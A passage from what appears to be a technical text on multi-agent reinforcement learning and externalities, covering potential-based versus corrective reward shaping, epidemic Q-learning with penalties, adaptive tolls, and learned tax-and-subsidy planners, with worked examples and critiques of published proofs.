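The best outcome is to protect only the center, because the virus then can't spread. Suppose the center and two outer computers are unprotected. Each has a 30% chance of infection and an expected loss of 3, which is less than the price of protection, so selfish owners leave things as they are. If the center's owner also counts the danger to the two neighbors at a weight of 1/8, that owner buys protection. The owners of the outer computers can then safely go without it.

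With a weight of 3/4, the owners of the outer computers worry enough about the center that all but one protect their own machines. The center's owner can then endanger only one neighbor, so he no longer thinks protection is worth buying. Eight owners pay for protection, although one purchase in the right place would have been enough.

The owners could still get stuck even if each of them cared only about the social cost. If the center's owner alone bought protection, that cost would rise from 30 to 30.25, and it would fall only after the other owners gave theirs up. As in Liu's game, the group needs several changes to reach a better outcome.

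Meier and colleagues also consider owners who divide a fixed amount of concern among all their neighbors. They state that, in this case, more concern never makes the worst equilibrium on a star worse. But when the center is unprotected, their proof mistakenly includes the cost to only one unprotected neighbor instead of all of them. With the correct sum, more concern can make the worst equilibrium worse here too. If protection costs 5.30 on the same ten-computer star, the worst equilibrium costs 51.5 with no concern, 14.3 with a weight of 0.2, and 47.8 with a weight of 0.9.

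These stars were chosen as awkward cases, and the paper's simulations gave more encouraging results. Meier and colleagues generated networks that combine local connections with some long-distance ones, started with every computer unprotected, and let the owners revise their choices in turn. The average social cost fell steadily as concern increased. Often it fell because the owners who bought protection were in more useful positions, not because more owners bought it. But even a little concern more than doubled the time the owners took to settle on their choices.

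## How shaping changes learned values

In machine learning, "reward shaping" usually means adding a term to an agent's cost or reward so that it learns faster but still ends up with the same behavior. It can also mean adding a corrective charge to change that behavior. These two kinds of shaping have different effects on the agent's Q-values, which are its learned estimates of each action's total cost.

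### A charge that comes back a round later

The standard way to speed up learning is potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives every state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its cost or reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are best for a single agent.

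To see why, suppose a designer uses such a term to try to stop A from dropping its filter in the server game. The discount factor is 0.5, and the state records what A did in the previous round. The designer sets the potential at 6 if A skipped and 0 if it protected. When A first skips, the shaping term adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 to A's cost, which equals the harm to a neighbor that protects. In the next round, the $-\Phi(s)$ part subtracts 6 from A's cost whatever A does, which cancels the earlier 3 after discounting. If A skips in every round, the shaping term adds 3 to its cost once and subtracts 3 in each later round, which also adds up to zero after discounting.

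If B always skips, A's Q-values are:

| Shaping | A's action last round | Protect | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 9 | 8 |
| Potential-based | Protected | 9 | 8 |
| Potential-based | Skipped | 3 | 2 |
| Charge of 3 for every skip | Either | 10 | 12 |

The potential lowers both Q-values by 6 in the state where A skipped last round and doesn't change them in the other state, so skipping still costs 1 less than protecting in both states. The corrective charge makes protecting cost 2 less than skipping.

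The same cancellation happens for any potential. Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because the positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next. (This assumes that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.) Only the starting state matters, so every Q-value in state $s$ shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$.

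*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) applies this argument to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes an agent's total reward by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so its best responses stay the same. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the others, so the equilibria also stay the same, however many of the agents have shaped rewards.

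If the game ends, the potential must be zero after the last round. Suppose A and B play ten rounds and the designer leaves the potential at 6 after a final skip. Shaping then adds 3 to A's cost of skipping in round ten, and no later round offsets it, so A protects in that round. In a one-round game, the same mistake would turn the shaping term into a real corrective charge.

### Why it cannot remove a social dilemma

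In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved a stronger theorem for games with any number of agents whose interests may partly conflict and partly agree. If each agent's added term is potential-based, the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original. If the terms are not potential-based, they may change the equilibria of some games.

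The proof of the second claim constructs such a game. Suppose an agent can go straight to the end for a reward of 1 or take a detour through a middle state for no reward. The agent goes straight, but if the designer adds a bonus of 2 for entering the middle state, it takes the detour. A potential-based term couldn't cause this change, because it would add the same total to both routes.

A term that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular game. A charge of 0.5 for skipping isn't potential-based, but both agents in the server game would still skip, because skipping saves them at least 1. The theorem is that potential-based terms, and no others, are harmless in every game.

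This safety is a problem for a designer who wants to correct an externality. If the server game is played once, or by agents that ignore the past, its only equilibrium is for both to skip, and potential-based shaping can't add another. A corrective charge works only if it changes the set of equilibria. A charge of 3 does this here, because mutual protection becomes an equilibrium and mutual skipping stops being one. Liu's penalty on infected agents also changes the game, because it rises with the agent's activity. With $\gamma = 0$, a potential-based term is just $-\Phi(s)$, which is the same whatever activity level the agent chooses.

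Garrido-Merchán makes the same contrast in a 2026 example. Giving each of two agents its own potential-based term does not change their equilibria. Replacing each agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, because cooperating then earns more whatever the other agent does. Garrido-Merchán says this may be a good engineering decision, but the engineer should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it. By the same reasoning, the monograph classifies a Pigouvian toll as shaping that is not potential-based.

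*ARMS* gives another condition under which shaping leaves equilibria unchanged, and it also applies when the new reward replaces the original. If the new reward ranks all possible sequences of events in the same order as the old one, each agent's best responses stay the same. A corrective charge has to change this order. Without a charge, A's lowest-cost outcome is to skip while B protects, at a cost of 0. With a charge of 3, that outcome has a higher cost for A than the 2 it incurs if both protect.

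The *ARMS* result requires a deterministic environment and other agents that don't randomize, because the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine an agent's choice when outcomes are uncertain. Given a choice between a sure cost of 4 and an even chance of 0 or 6, an agent takes the gamble, whose expected cost is 3. If a new cost function changes the 6 to 10, the three outcomes keep their order, but the gamble now costs 5 on average and the agent chooses the sure cost.

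*The Game Changer Problem* (2026) studies designers who openly rewrite the game. The designer picks an action for each agent, then replaces the agents' payoffs with rewards from a fixed list so that this combination of actions becomes the only equilibrium. Two different reward values are enough to make each agent's assigned action strictly best whatever the others do. In the server game, a reward of 1 for protecting and 0 for skipping would make protecting strictly best. The agents' own costs would then not affect what they learn, so this method would work just as well for installing a harmful outcome.

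### Steering learners toward an existing equilibrium

Potential-based shaping can still affect where a group of learners ends up. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different Q-values. A learner shaped with a potential $\Phi$ makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state, provided both have the same experiences. The differences in Q-value between actions are also the same for both learners, so they behave alike under common exploration rules such as epsilon-greedy.

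For a single Q-learner with enough exploration, a different starting point changes only how long learning takes. With several learners, it may also change which equilibrium they reach, because what each one explores affects what the others experience. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route that earns 9 and a risky route on which both agents must pick an action. They earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The game has equilibria on the safe route and at each of the two matches, but none at a mismatch.

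They ran Q-learners 100 times in each of four conditions:

| Added reward | Where the learners ended up |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favors matching | Matching in 100% |
| Potential that favors mismatching | The safe route; matching in 0% |
| Bonus for mismatching, not potential-based | Mismatching |

The bad potential made the outcome worse, but it still left the agents at one of the original equilibria. The bonus that wasn't potential-based created a new equilibrium because it gave a reward of 30 for reaching the mismatch, which outweighed the loss of 10.

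Potential-based shaping can therefore help if the social optimum is already an equilibrium that learners sometimes miss, as in the two-airline game. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) found in preliminary experiments that an agent with shaped rewards could lead adaptive opponents to cooperate stably. This is consistent with the condition above because the experiments used the repeated game, where cooperation can already be an equilibrium if the agents are patient and react to one another's past actions.

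*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) also uses added rewards to select an equilibrium. In a scenario with four appliances and two equilibria, one of them the social optimum, the learning agents tended toward the worse equilibrium without an added reward. They reached the optimum more often when they received a bonus for cooperating.

A potential can reward what looks like cooperation without changing anyone's incentives. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams in a football simulator. As the potential, they used a score from a model that compares images with text, which rated how well each state of the match fit an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". The teams won more often and played more sensibly by human standards.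 Teammates in that simulator share a reward, so they had a reason to cooperate without the potential. For self-interested agents, the same potential would only guide exploration.

Lu and colleagues point out that the ideal potential is the value of each state at equilibrium. If B always skips, this value is 8 in every state of the server game. The added term is then 0.5 × 8 − 8 = −4 per round, which lowers A's Q-values to 1 for protecting and 0 for skipping. These are also the shaped costs of the current round, so A could choose correctly without looking ahead. But the designer would have to solve the game first, and the shaping would only make A learn to skip sooner.

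### Fifty learners in an epidemic

Liu's Q-learning experiment shows how a corrective charge changes learned values. It starts with one of 50 agents infected and sets the weight on inactivity, $\alpha$, to 1. Each day, every agent chooses an activity level of 0 (stay at home), 1/50 or 10/50. All the agents share one Q-table with 300 entries, one for each combination of an agent's own health, the number of agents infected and the activity level. They can share it because they have the same cost function, and sharing lets each agent learn from the others' experience.

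Every entry starts at 10, far more than any action costs in the long run. An action that nobody has tried therefore looks expensive, and the agents depend on random exploration to find out otherwise. They train for 200 episodes, exploring half the time at first and not at all by the end. Liu compares three cases:

| Discount factor | Cost | Infected agents learn to choose | Healthy agents learn to choose |
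|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Private | 10/50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Private | 10/50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Shaped | 0 | 10/50 if few are infected, 0 if many are |

Patience alone didn't change anyone's choice, but it helped healthy agents learn sooner to stay at home. With the shaped cost, the infected agents stayed at home instead, and healthy agents went out while the number infected was small.

Healthy agents still stayed at home when many others were infected, even though infected agents preferred to stay at home too. Liu explains that this is because infected agents sometimes go out at random while exploring. Suppose they explore a quarter of the time, choosing each activity level equally often. A healthy agent with an activity level of 10/50 then has about a 1.8% chance per day of catching the disease from any one infected agent. Going out lowers its inactivity costs by 0.081, so even if it cares only about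 today, it should go out when up to four agents are infected and stay at home when there are five or more.

This caution would be unnecessary once exploration stopped. But if few agents catch the disease in later episodes, the agents have little chance to revise their Q-values for a large outbreak, so those values may still reflect the risks of early training.

Liu also found that the number of infections grew more slowly during training with the shaped cost than without it, and attributes this to infected agents being less active. A calculation suggests that the healthy agents' caution also matters. If everyone again explores a quarter of the time and otherwise makes the choices in the table, then with one agent infected, the daily chance that it infects a particular healthy agent is 1.6% with or without the penalty, because the penalty only makes the two groups swap choices. With many infected,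 the penalty leads both groups to stay at home unless they are exploring, and the chance for each pair of infected and healthy agents is 0.2%, compared with 1.6% without the penalty.

In the final episode, with exploration switched off, the number of infected agents stays at one in all three cases. The penalty changes who stays at home, from 49 healthy agents to one infected agent, and reduces the social cost from 19.3 to 15.4 per day.

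### Working out the values by hand

The problem is small enough to calculate what the agents should learn. With $\alpha = 1$, the burden of inactivity is 0.368 at an activity level of 0, 0.360 at 1/50 and 0.287 at 10/50. An infected agent also has a cost of 1 for being infected. Under the penalty from the four-agent example, $q(u) = u$, it pays its activity level as well. If there is one infected agent and only the current day counts, the Q-values are:

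| | 0 | 1/50 | 10/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, no penalty | **1.368** | **1.360** | **1.287** |
| Infected, with penalty | **1.368** | **1.380** | **1.487** |
| Healthy, infected agent at 10/50 | **0.368** | **0.380** | **0.487** |
| Healthy, infected agent at home | **0.368** | **0.360** | **0.287** |

The penalty reverses the infected agent's ranking of its three choices. It never applies to healthy agents, but their ranking reverses too, because going out is no longer risky once the infected agent stays at home.

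These are expected costs, and Liu's agents would not have learned them exactly. Their learning rate was 1, so each update replaced the old Q-value with the new result instead of averaging the two. If only the current day counts, a healthy agent at 10/50 has a cost of 1.287 if it catches the disease and 0.287 if it doesn't. Its Q-value would jump between those two numbers instead of settling at 0.487. A lower learning rate would have made these jumps smaller.

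With a discount factor of 0.5, the Q-values also include what happens on later days:

| | 0 | 1/50 | 10/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, no penalty | 2.654 | 2.647 | 2.573 |
| Infected, with penalty | 2.736 | 2.748 | 2.854 |
| Healthy, infected agent at 10/50 | 0.736 | 0.767 | 1.038 |
| Healthy, infected agent at home | 0.654 | 0.647 | 0.573 |

Patience makes healthy agents more cautious because infection is permanent. In the table, while the infected agent is active, choosing 10/50 costs a healthy agent 0.119 more than staying at home if only today counts, and 0.302 more at a discount factor of 0.5.

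The infected agent's Q-value for staying at home rises from 2.654 to 2.736, even though the penalty for that action is zero. A Q-value assumes that the agent takes its best action from the next day on. Without the penalty, the agent stays at home today and goes out every day after that. With the penalty, it also stays at home on all the later days. Each of those days costs it 0.081 more, and the extra costs add up to 0.081 after discounting.

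A healthy agent's Q-value for staying at home, by contrast, falls from 0.736 to 0.654, because the agent can now go out safely the next day. Liu reports that this value doesn't change. That is correct when so many agents are infected that healthy agents would stay at home the next day anyway, but not when only one agent is infected.

### The charge and the other agents' response

A corrective charge therefore reaches an agent's Q-values in two ways: through what the agent itself pays or does to avoid paying, and through what the other agents do differently. In Liu's model, these effects fall almost entirely on different agents. An infected agent's cost doesn't depend on anyone else, so only the charge affects its Q-values. A healthy agent never pays the charge, so its Q-values change mainly because the infected agent stays at home. (A patient healthy agent also takes account of the charge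 it would face if it became infected. While the infected agent is still active, this raises the Q-value of 10/50 by 0.016.)

In most games, both effects reach the same agent. Suppose A and B each pay 3 whenever they skip in the server game, again with a discount factor of 0.5. These are A's Q-values before the charge, after the charge but before B responds, and after B responds:

| | Protect | Skip |
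|---|---|---|
| No charge, B skips | 9 | 8 |
| Charge, B still skips | 10 | 12 |
| Charge, B protects | 4 | 5 |

The charge alone raises the cost of A's best option from 8 to 10. That cost falls to 4 only once B also starts to protect. During training the two changes overlap, so A's Q-values may rise before they fall. A designer who stopped the run early, or who charged only A, might wrongly conclude that the charge was too high.

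To separate the direct effect of the charge from the effect of other agents' responses, the designer can hold the other agents' policies fixed and let one agent relearn under the charge. Any change in that agent's Q-values then comes from the charge alone. The designer can then let the other agents learn too and measure how much further the Q-values change.

### Keeping track of the true cost

Shaped Q-values can fall without anyone being better off. In the potential-based example, the cost of A's best option fell from 8 to 2 in one state even though A and B behaved as before. A subsidy also lowers an agent's shaped cost, even if it pays for something the agent would have done anyway.

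Shaped values can also stay the same when outcomes improve. On Pigou's two roads, the correct toll shortened the average trip but left every driver's shaped cost unchanged. Averaging over the whole Q-table is misleading too, because it includes actions that nobody takes. If Liu's penalty were ten times as large, the infected agent's Q-value for 10/50 would rise from 2.854 to 4.654, but the agent would still stay at home and the social cost would be the same.

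In Liu's experiment, nobody pays the penalty at the activity levels the agents finally choose, so those shaped values equal private costs. The infected agent is worse off by 0.163 (2.736 compared with 2.573), and each of the 49 healthy agents is better off by the same amount (0.573 compared with 0.736). The designer can't generally rely on shaped values to equal private costs, because they do so only when no one pays a charge, now or later.

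Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that classical reward shaping still uses the original objective as the standard for evaluation. With several agents and a corrective charge, the corresponding standard is the social cost, excluding the charges. The agents learn from their shaped costs, while the designer records their private costs separately.

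If the designer also wants to know the long-run private cost of what an agent does, a second estimate can run alongside the Q-table:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\left[\,l + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right].$$

Here $l$ is the private cost of the action the agent took. Unlike the Q-learning update, this formula has no minimum over actions, because the agent chooses the action with the lowest shaped cost, which may not have the lowest private cost. For Liu's infected agent, the estimate settles at 2.736, the cost of staying at home every day. Ordinary Q-learning on the private costs would give the agent's best action a value of 2.573, the cost of going out every day, which the agent no longer does under the penalty.

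## Learning the charge while the agents learn

In the examples so far, the designer worked out the charge before the agents responded to it. Often, though, the designer has to find the right charge while the agents are still adapting to the previous one. Each adjustment changes the agents' behavior, which the designer is also using to work out what the charge should be.

### Moving the charge toward the observed harm

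Maheshwari and colleagues propose that the designer watch what the agents do, calculate the harm of each agent's last unit, and move the charge part of the way toward it. If $x_k$ stands for the agents' actions in round $k$ and $p_k$ for their charges per unit, the two sides update as follows:

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\eta_k)\,x_k + \eta_k\,f(x_k, p_k)$$

$$p_{k+1} = (1-\beta_k)\,p_k + \beta_k\,e(x_k)$$

The function $f$ is the agents' learning rule, such as each agent's best response to the current actions and charges. The function $e$ gives each agent's marginal externality. The step sizes $\eta_k$ and $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, set how far the agents and the designer move in each round.

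Pigou's two-road example shows why the designer should not adjust the toll too fast. Travel time on the second road rises with traffic, and the marginal harm equals the share of drivers using that road. Suppose drivers adapt fully to each toll, and the designer sets the next toll equal to the harm just observed. With no toll, everyone uses the second road and the harm is 1. The designer sets a toll of 1, the road empties, and the harm falls to 0. The toll then returns to 0 and the cycle repeats, with an average trip of one hour in every round.

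If the designer instead moves the toll a tenth of the way each time, it goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and reaches 0.446 after ten updates. The average trip is then within about 10 seconds of the optimal 45 minutes.

Maheshwari and colleagues require the designer's step size $\beta_k$ to shrink faster than the agents' step size $\eta_k$, so that $\beta_k/\eta_k$ tends to zero. Both must still shrink slowly enough that neither the designer nor the agents stop before converging. One permitted choice is $\eta_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k = 1/k$, which makes the agents' step size about 40 times the designer's by round 10,000. The charge then changes slowly enough for the agents to settle at the equilibrium for its current value.

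This condition is enough for the proof, but it isn't always necessary. On Pigou's roads, the toll can follow traffic instantly if only a few drivers change roads at a time. The cycle above arises because the toll and the traffic both change by large amounts.

When the social cost is strictly convex, the process can stop only at the social optimum. At a fixed point, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium and each agent's charge equals its marginal externality, so $p = e(x)$. Each agent's marginal shaped cost then equals the marginal social cost, so by strict convexity the equilibrium is the optimum. The fixed-point charges are also unique, because they must equal the marginal externalities at that optimum.

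The proof also requires a single equilibrium for each set of charges, which must shift smoothly as the charges change. To reach the fixed point, the agents' learning must also converge whenever the charges are held constant, which doesn't always happen, and the designer's slow adjustment must be stable. Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point for a class of games with quadratic costs, but for road networks only if the tolls start close enough to the right values.

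In general, the designer needs to know the agents' marginal costs at their current actions. It doesn't need to know their costs at other actions or how they learn. For a toll, the amount of traffic and the rate at which travel time rises with it are enough.

### When a small change in the toll does nothing

A designer could instead adjust the charges in whichever direction lowers the social cost. Maheshwari and colleagues show how this can fail on two identical roads, each of which takes as many hours as the share of drivers using it. If the tolls differ by $d$, the average trip takes

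$$\frac{1+d^2}{2}$$

hours as long as $d$ is at most 1. For any larger gap, everyone takes the road with the lower toll and the trip takes an hour.

Suppose the tolls are 1.5 and 0, with every driver on the untolled road. Changing either toll slightly moves no drivers, so the slope of the social cost is zero and a designer who follows it leaves the tolls unchanged. The externality rule still changes the tolls, because the harm is 0 on the empty road and 1 on the full one. If the designer moves each toll a tenth of the way toward these values at each step, the gap between the tolls falls from 1.5 to 1.25, 1.03 and then 0.82, when drivers begin to return to the empty road. The tolls eventually settle at 1/2 on each road.

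However, the designer gets stuck only when starting from a very bad pair of tolls. With no tolls, drivers already split evenly, which is the optimum. Following the slope in small steps from any gap below 1 also leads to the optimum. But this method requires more information, because the designer has to know how the equilibrium would shift if the charges changed.

### A planner that learns by trial and error

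A designer who can't calculate the marginal harm can try different payments and see how they affect the agents' total reward. This makes the designer a reinforcement learner too, often called a "planner" in papers on this approach.

One common test is a small game called Escape Room. An agent that goes to the door earns 10 and ends the episode, but only if enough other agents are pulling a lever. An agent loses 1 for any other move. With two agents, one has to pull the lever, so the highest total is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents, two have to pull it, so the highest total is 8. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 and gets nothing, so self-interested agents tend to stay where they are.

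Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, found that planners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded at this game in only one of eight runs. The successful run used the same random seed that the researchers had used to tune the settings. They explain that a payment affects the agents' behavior only after the agents have learned from it, often many episodes later. The planner's score for the current episode therefore omits the payment's benefit but includes its cost, because the researchers subtracted payments from the score.

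Their own method, MetaGrad, follows the effect of a payment through the agents' learning:

1. The agents play an episode under the current incentives and update their policies.
2. The updated agents play another episode.
3. The designer calculates how slightly different incentives would have changed the agents' updates and, through them, the total reward in the new episode. It then adjusts the incentives accordingly.

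With five agents and two needed at the lever, MetaGrad reached the maximum score of about 26. The three agents at the door earn a total of 30, from which the score subtracts the total of 2 lost by the two at the lever and the incentive of just over 1 that each of those two needs to go there. The calculation in step 3 requires access to the agents' policy parameters and gradients, although Yang and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead use models trained to imitate the agents.

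MetaGrad's lookahead in these experiments was only one update, which can be too short. Yang and colleagues also tested it as a tax authority in a simulated economy, where its score was productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. By episode 1,300 of one run, it had learned to tax skilled agents heavily, which made incomes nearly equal and raised the score. The skilled agents then learned to earn less, and productivity fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900. MetaGrad later changed the taxes, and productivity recovered.

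### Taxes, allowances and a bank

Hua and colleagues, whose method appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, returned to a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning but had it redistribute the agents' rewards. Agent $i$'s shaped reward is

$$\hat r_i = (1-\theta_i)\,r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j.$$

The planner takes a share $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s reward and gives that agent a share $\delta_i$ of the revenue. In the two-agent Escape Room, suppose the planner taxes the agent at the door at 20% and gives all the revenue to the agent at the lever. The agent at the door keeps 8, and the agent at the lever receives 2 and ends up with 1. Pulling the lever is now better than doing nothing. Each agent would still prefer to be the one at the door, but if both go there, both lose 1.

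In each step, the planner observes the state of the whole environment, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of a "bank" that holds unspent taxes. It chooses all the tax rates and allowance shares, and how much to withdraw from the bank. Its reward is the sum of the agents' original rewards. The bank lets the planner collect taxes at one time and spend them at another, so its training also includes a penalty proportional to

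$$\left|\sum_t \sum_i F_i^t\right|,$$

where $F_i^t$ is what agent $i$ receives in step $t$ minus what it pays. The penalty discourages the planner from paying out more or less than it collects over an episode.

The tax is a percentage of reward, so taxing a loss refunds part of it. An agent can't be taxed when its reward is zero, however much harm it is doing.

Hua and colleagues report that their method quickly reached the optimum in Escape Room with two and with three agents. (The optimal totals are 9 and 8 respectively, but the paper prints them in reverse order.) The planner taxed the agent at the door and paid those at the lever. Agents without incentives failed completely. Agents that could reward each other did better but were less stable, and sometimes an agent stopped cooperating.

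It's not clear why ordinary reinforcement learning worked here when it had usually failed for Yang and colleagues. One possible reason is that a transfer between agents leaves total reward unchanged, so the planner loses nothing in the current episode by making one. Hua and colleagues didn't test this explanation or compare their method with MetaGrad.

### Who cleans and who pays

Cleanup is a harder test. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick and nothing for cleaning up waste, which builds up and slows the growth of new apples. Hua and colleagues start each episode with so much waste that no apples grow until an agent cleans some up.

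With two agents on a small 7-by-7 map, their method came close to the best possible total. So did most of the alternatives, including standard learners with no added incentives, so this result is weak evidence of the tax's effect. On a 10-by-10 map, some alternatives did much worse, including one that makes agents averse to inequality. With five agents on an 18-by-25 map, the planner's agents earned more in total than standard learners and than two methods that reward agents for influence or curiosity.

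Hua and colleagues describe one of these five-agent episodes in detail:

| Agents | What they did | Taxes and allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | Picked apples full-time | Paid heavy taxes |
| 1 and 2 | Cleaned at first, then divided their time between cleaning and picking | Received allowances for cleaning and paid taxes on apples |
| 4 | Cleaned full-time | Received large allowances |

They interpret the taxes on agents 0 and 3 as charges for the harm those agents do. But the planner would tax agents that pick apples even if picking harmed nobody, because it needs revenue to pay the cleaners and only agents that pick apples have any reward to tax.

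Hua and colleagues offer two theorems to connect the planner's rates to the optimal tax. They state in Theorem 1 that some set of rates always reproduces that tax, and in Theorem 2 that a planner that maximizes total reward arrives at a tax "qualitatively equivalent" to it. Both theorems cover one agent at a time and leave out the agents' influence on one another, so they don't establish whether a group of learners would reach the optimum together. Theorem 2 also assumes that the planner finds its best policy, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

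In the proof of Theorem 1, the tax rate is an agent's externality divided by its reward. This rate is undefined if the reward is zero, and it is 300% if an agent earns 1 by causing 3 units of harm. The planner's network for Escape Room can't set a rate above 100%.

"Qualitatively equivalent" means only that no agent still prefers an action that lowers the total reward. Many taxes satisfy this, such as any charge above 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. The total reward is the same under all these charges, so a planner that learns from the total gets no signal favoring the charge that equals the harm. Its tax rates may therefore create good incentives without measuring the externality.

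### Finding the price of one action

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* proposes a more systematic search for a designer who deals with a single learning agent and bears the harm itself. The designer starts by finding the smallest payment that would make the agent take each action in each state. This is the gap between the agent's best Q-value and its Q-value for that action:

$$\tau^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a).$$

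(These are Q-values for rewards, so higher is better.)

The designer can't see the Q-values, so it uses binary search to find the smallest payment that works. Suppose the polluting firm from earlier can make 6 units for a profit of 42 or 10 units for a profit of 50, and the designer believes the smallest payment that would persuade it to make 6 is between 0 and 20. The firm accepts an offer of 10, rejects 5 and 7.5, and accepts 8.75 and 8.125. After these five offers, the designer knows the payment lies between 7.5 and 8.125, a range that contains the true value of 8.

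A learning agent may respond wrongly to a new offer at first, so the designer must repeat each offer over many episodes and see which action the agent usually takes. The theorem assumes that over $T$ episodes the agent's regret grows no faster than $T^\kappa$, with $\kappa$ below 1. Each round of offers must include on the order of $T^\alpha$ visits to every state, with $\alpha$ above $\kappa$. For $\kappa = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.75$ and a million episodes, that is roughly 32,000 visits per state, ignoring constants.

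Once the designer knows the prices, it can get the agent to take any action by paying for it. It uses a no-regret learning algorithm to decide which actions are worth buying, and subtracts each payment from its own reward. This leads it to maximize the two parties' total reward. If $V(s)$ is the agent's best Q-value in state $s$, then subtracting the payment $\tau^*(s,a)$ is the same, on average, as adding the agent's reward plus $V(s') - V(s)$. The $V$ terms are potential-based shaping, so they don't affect which actions are best.

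The theorem's definition of a rational agent should compare the agent's earnings with those of the best policy given the payments. As printed, it compares them with those of the policy that would be best without payments. An agent that always followed that policy and ignored every offer would then have zero regret, yet the designer could never influence it. The paper's simulation doesn't test the search, because it uses one fixed subsidy.

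### Rewards and policies set in advance

A designer who chooses the incentives before the agents start to learn doesn't have to keep adjusting them as the agents' behavior changes. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, do this for agents that share an apple tree. Apples grow back faster when more of them are left, and if the agents eat the last one, none grow back.

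They recorded 500 episodes of agents moving at random and removed some of the apples halfway through each one. They then scored every episode on how well the group coped, using the apples eaten, the apples left, inequality between agents and how long agents went without food. They fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to the episodes with higher scores. In the version that worked best, each agent receives this shared reward plus its own reward for eating.

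Two agents trained this way ate the last apple in only 13.2% of 500 test episodes. In a larger environment with four agents and three trees, the results were:

| Training | Apples eaten per agent | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward plus own reward | 22.9 | 6 of 50 |
| Own reward only | 16.7 | 25 of 50 |
| None (random moves) | 14.5 | 50 of 50 |

Both agents receive the same shared reward whichever of them empties the tree, so it doesn't charge each agent for the harm it causes. The method also depends heavily on the score. Some of the fitted rewards produced agents that scored well by leaving most of the apples uneaten, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also considered consumption and other measures when choosing among 27 configurations. The reward they chose uses six features they designed by hand, such as each agent's distance to the nearest apple.

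Regulators in epidemic models can also set their policy in advance by predicting how the population will respond. These models usually treat the population as a mean-field game, in which the population is so large that each person responds only to overall conditions and has no noticeable effect on them. In *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics* (Aurell, Carmona and colleagues, 2020), a regulator recommends a level of social contact for healthy, infected and recovered people, and the model penalizes people for deviating from it. The regulator also makes a final payment to each person, because the population can reject a policy that would leave people too badly off.

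Aurell and colleagues first simulated fixed policies over 50 days. A lockdown in the first ten days reduced total infections more than one in the last ten. This is a weak test of timing, because the late lockdown began well after infections would have peaked, and any benefit after day 50 didn't count.

Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint*, add vaccination and a limited budget. In their model, a healthy person's contact level in equilibrium is

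$$\lambda - \frac{bZ}{2}\,(u_I - u_S),$$

where $\lambda$ is the recommended level, $b$ is the transmission rate and $Z$ is the share of people infected times their contact level. The last factor is how much higher a person's expected future cost is if infected than if healthy. Healthy people therefore stay below the recommended level to protect themselves. Infected people have nothing left to catch, so they follow the recommendation exactly, and only because it is costly to deviate. Like Liu's penalty in the earlier epidemic model, this cost makes infected people limit their activity for the sake of others.

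The regulator can overspend but incurs a penalty for any deficit at the end. In a 70-day simulation, its best policy was to spend heavily on vaccination early and then cut back. Infections stayed lower than with almost no regulation. They also stayed lower than when the regulator simply followed the health authority's recommendations, and the final deficit was smaller.

This policy is best for the regulator but not necessarily for society, because the regulator's objective in Liu and Dayanıklı's model includes infections, the deficit and departures from official advice, but not what people lose by limiting their contacts. The regulator commits to a full schedule at the start and doesn't revise it if the epidemic turns out differently than expected. Their proof that the equations have a unique solution covers only sufficiently short periods.

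### What the designer has to know

A designer that knows less about the harm generally has to observe more, or assume more about how the agents learn:

| Method | What the designer needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Maheshwari and colleagues | The marginal harm at current behavior | The agents' learning rule |
| Hua and colleagues | The full state, and all actions and rewards | A formula for the harm |
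| Yang and colleagues | The agents' policies and how they update, or good imitations | A formula for the harm |
| *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* | The agent's choices under repeated offers, and the designer's own reward | The agent's reward |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | Full records of past episodes, including when each disruption began, and a score for the group | The harm done by each agent |
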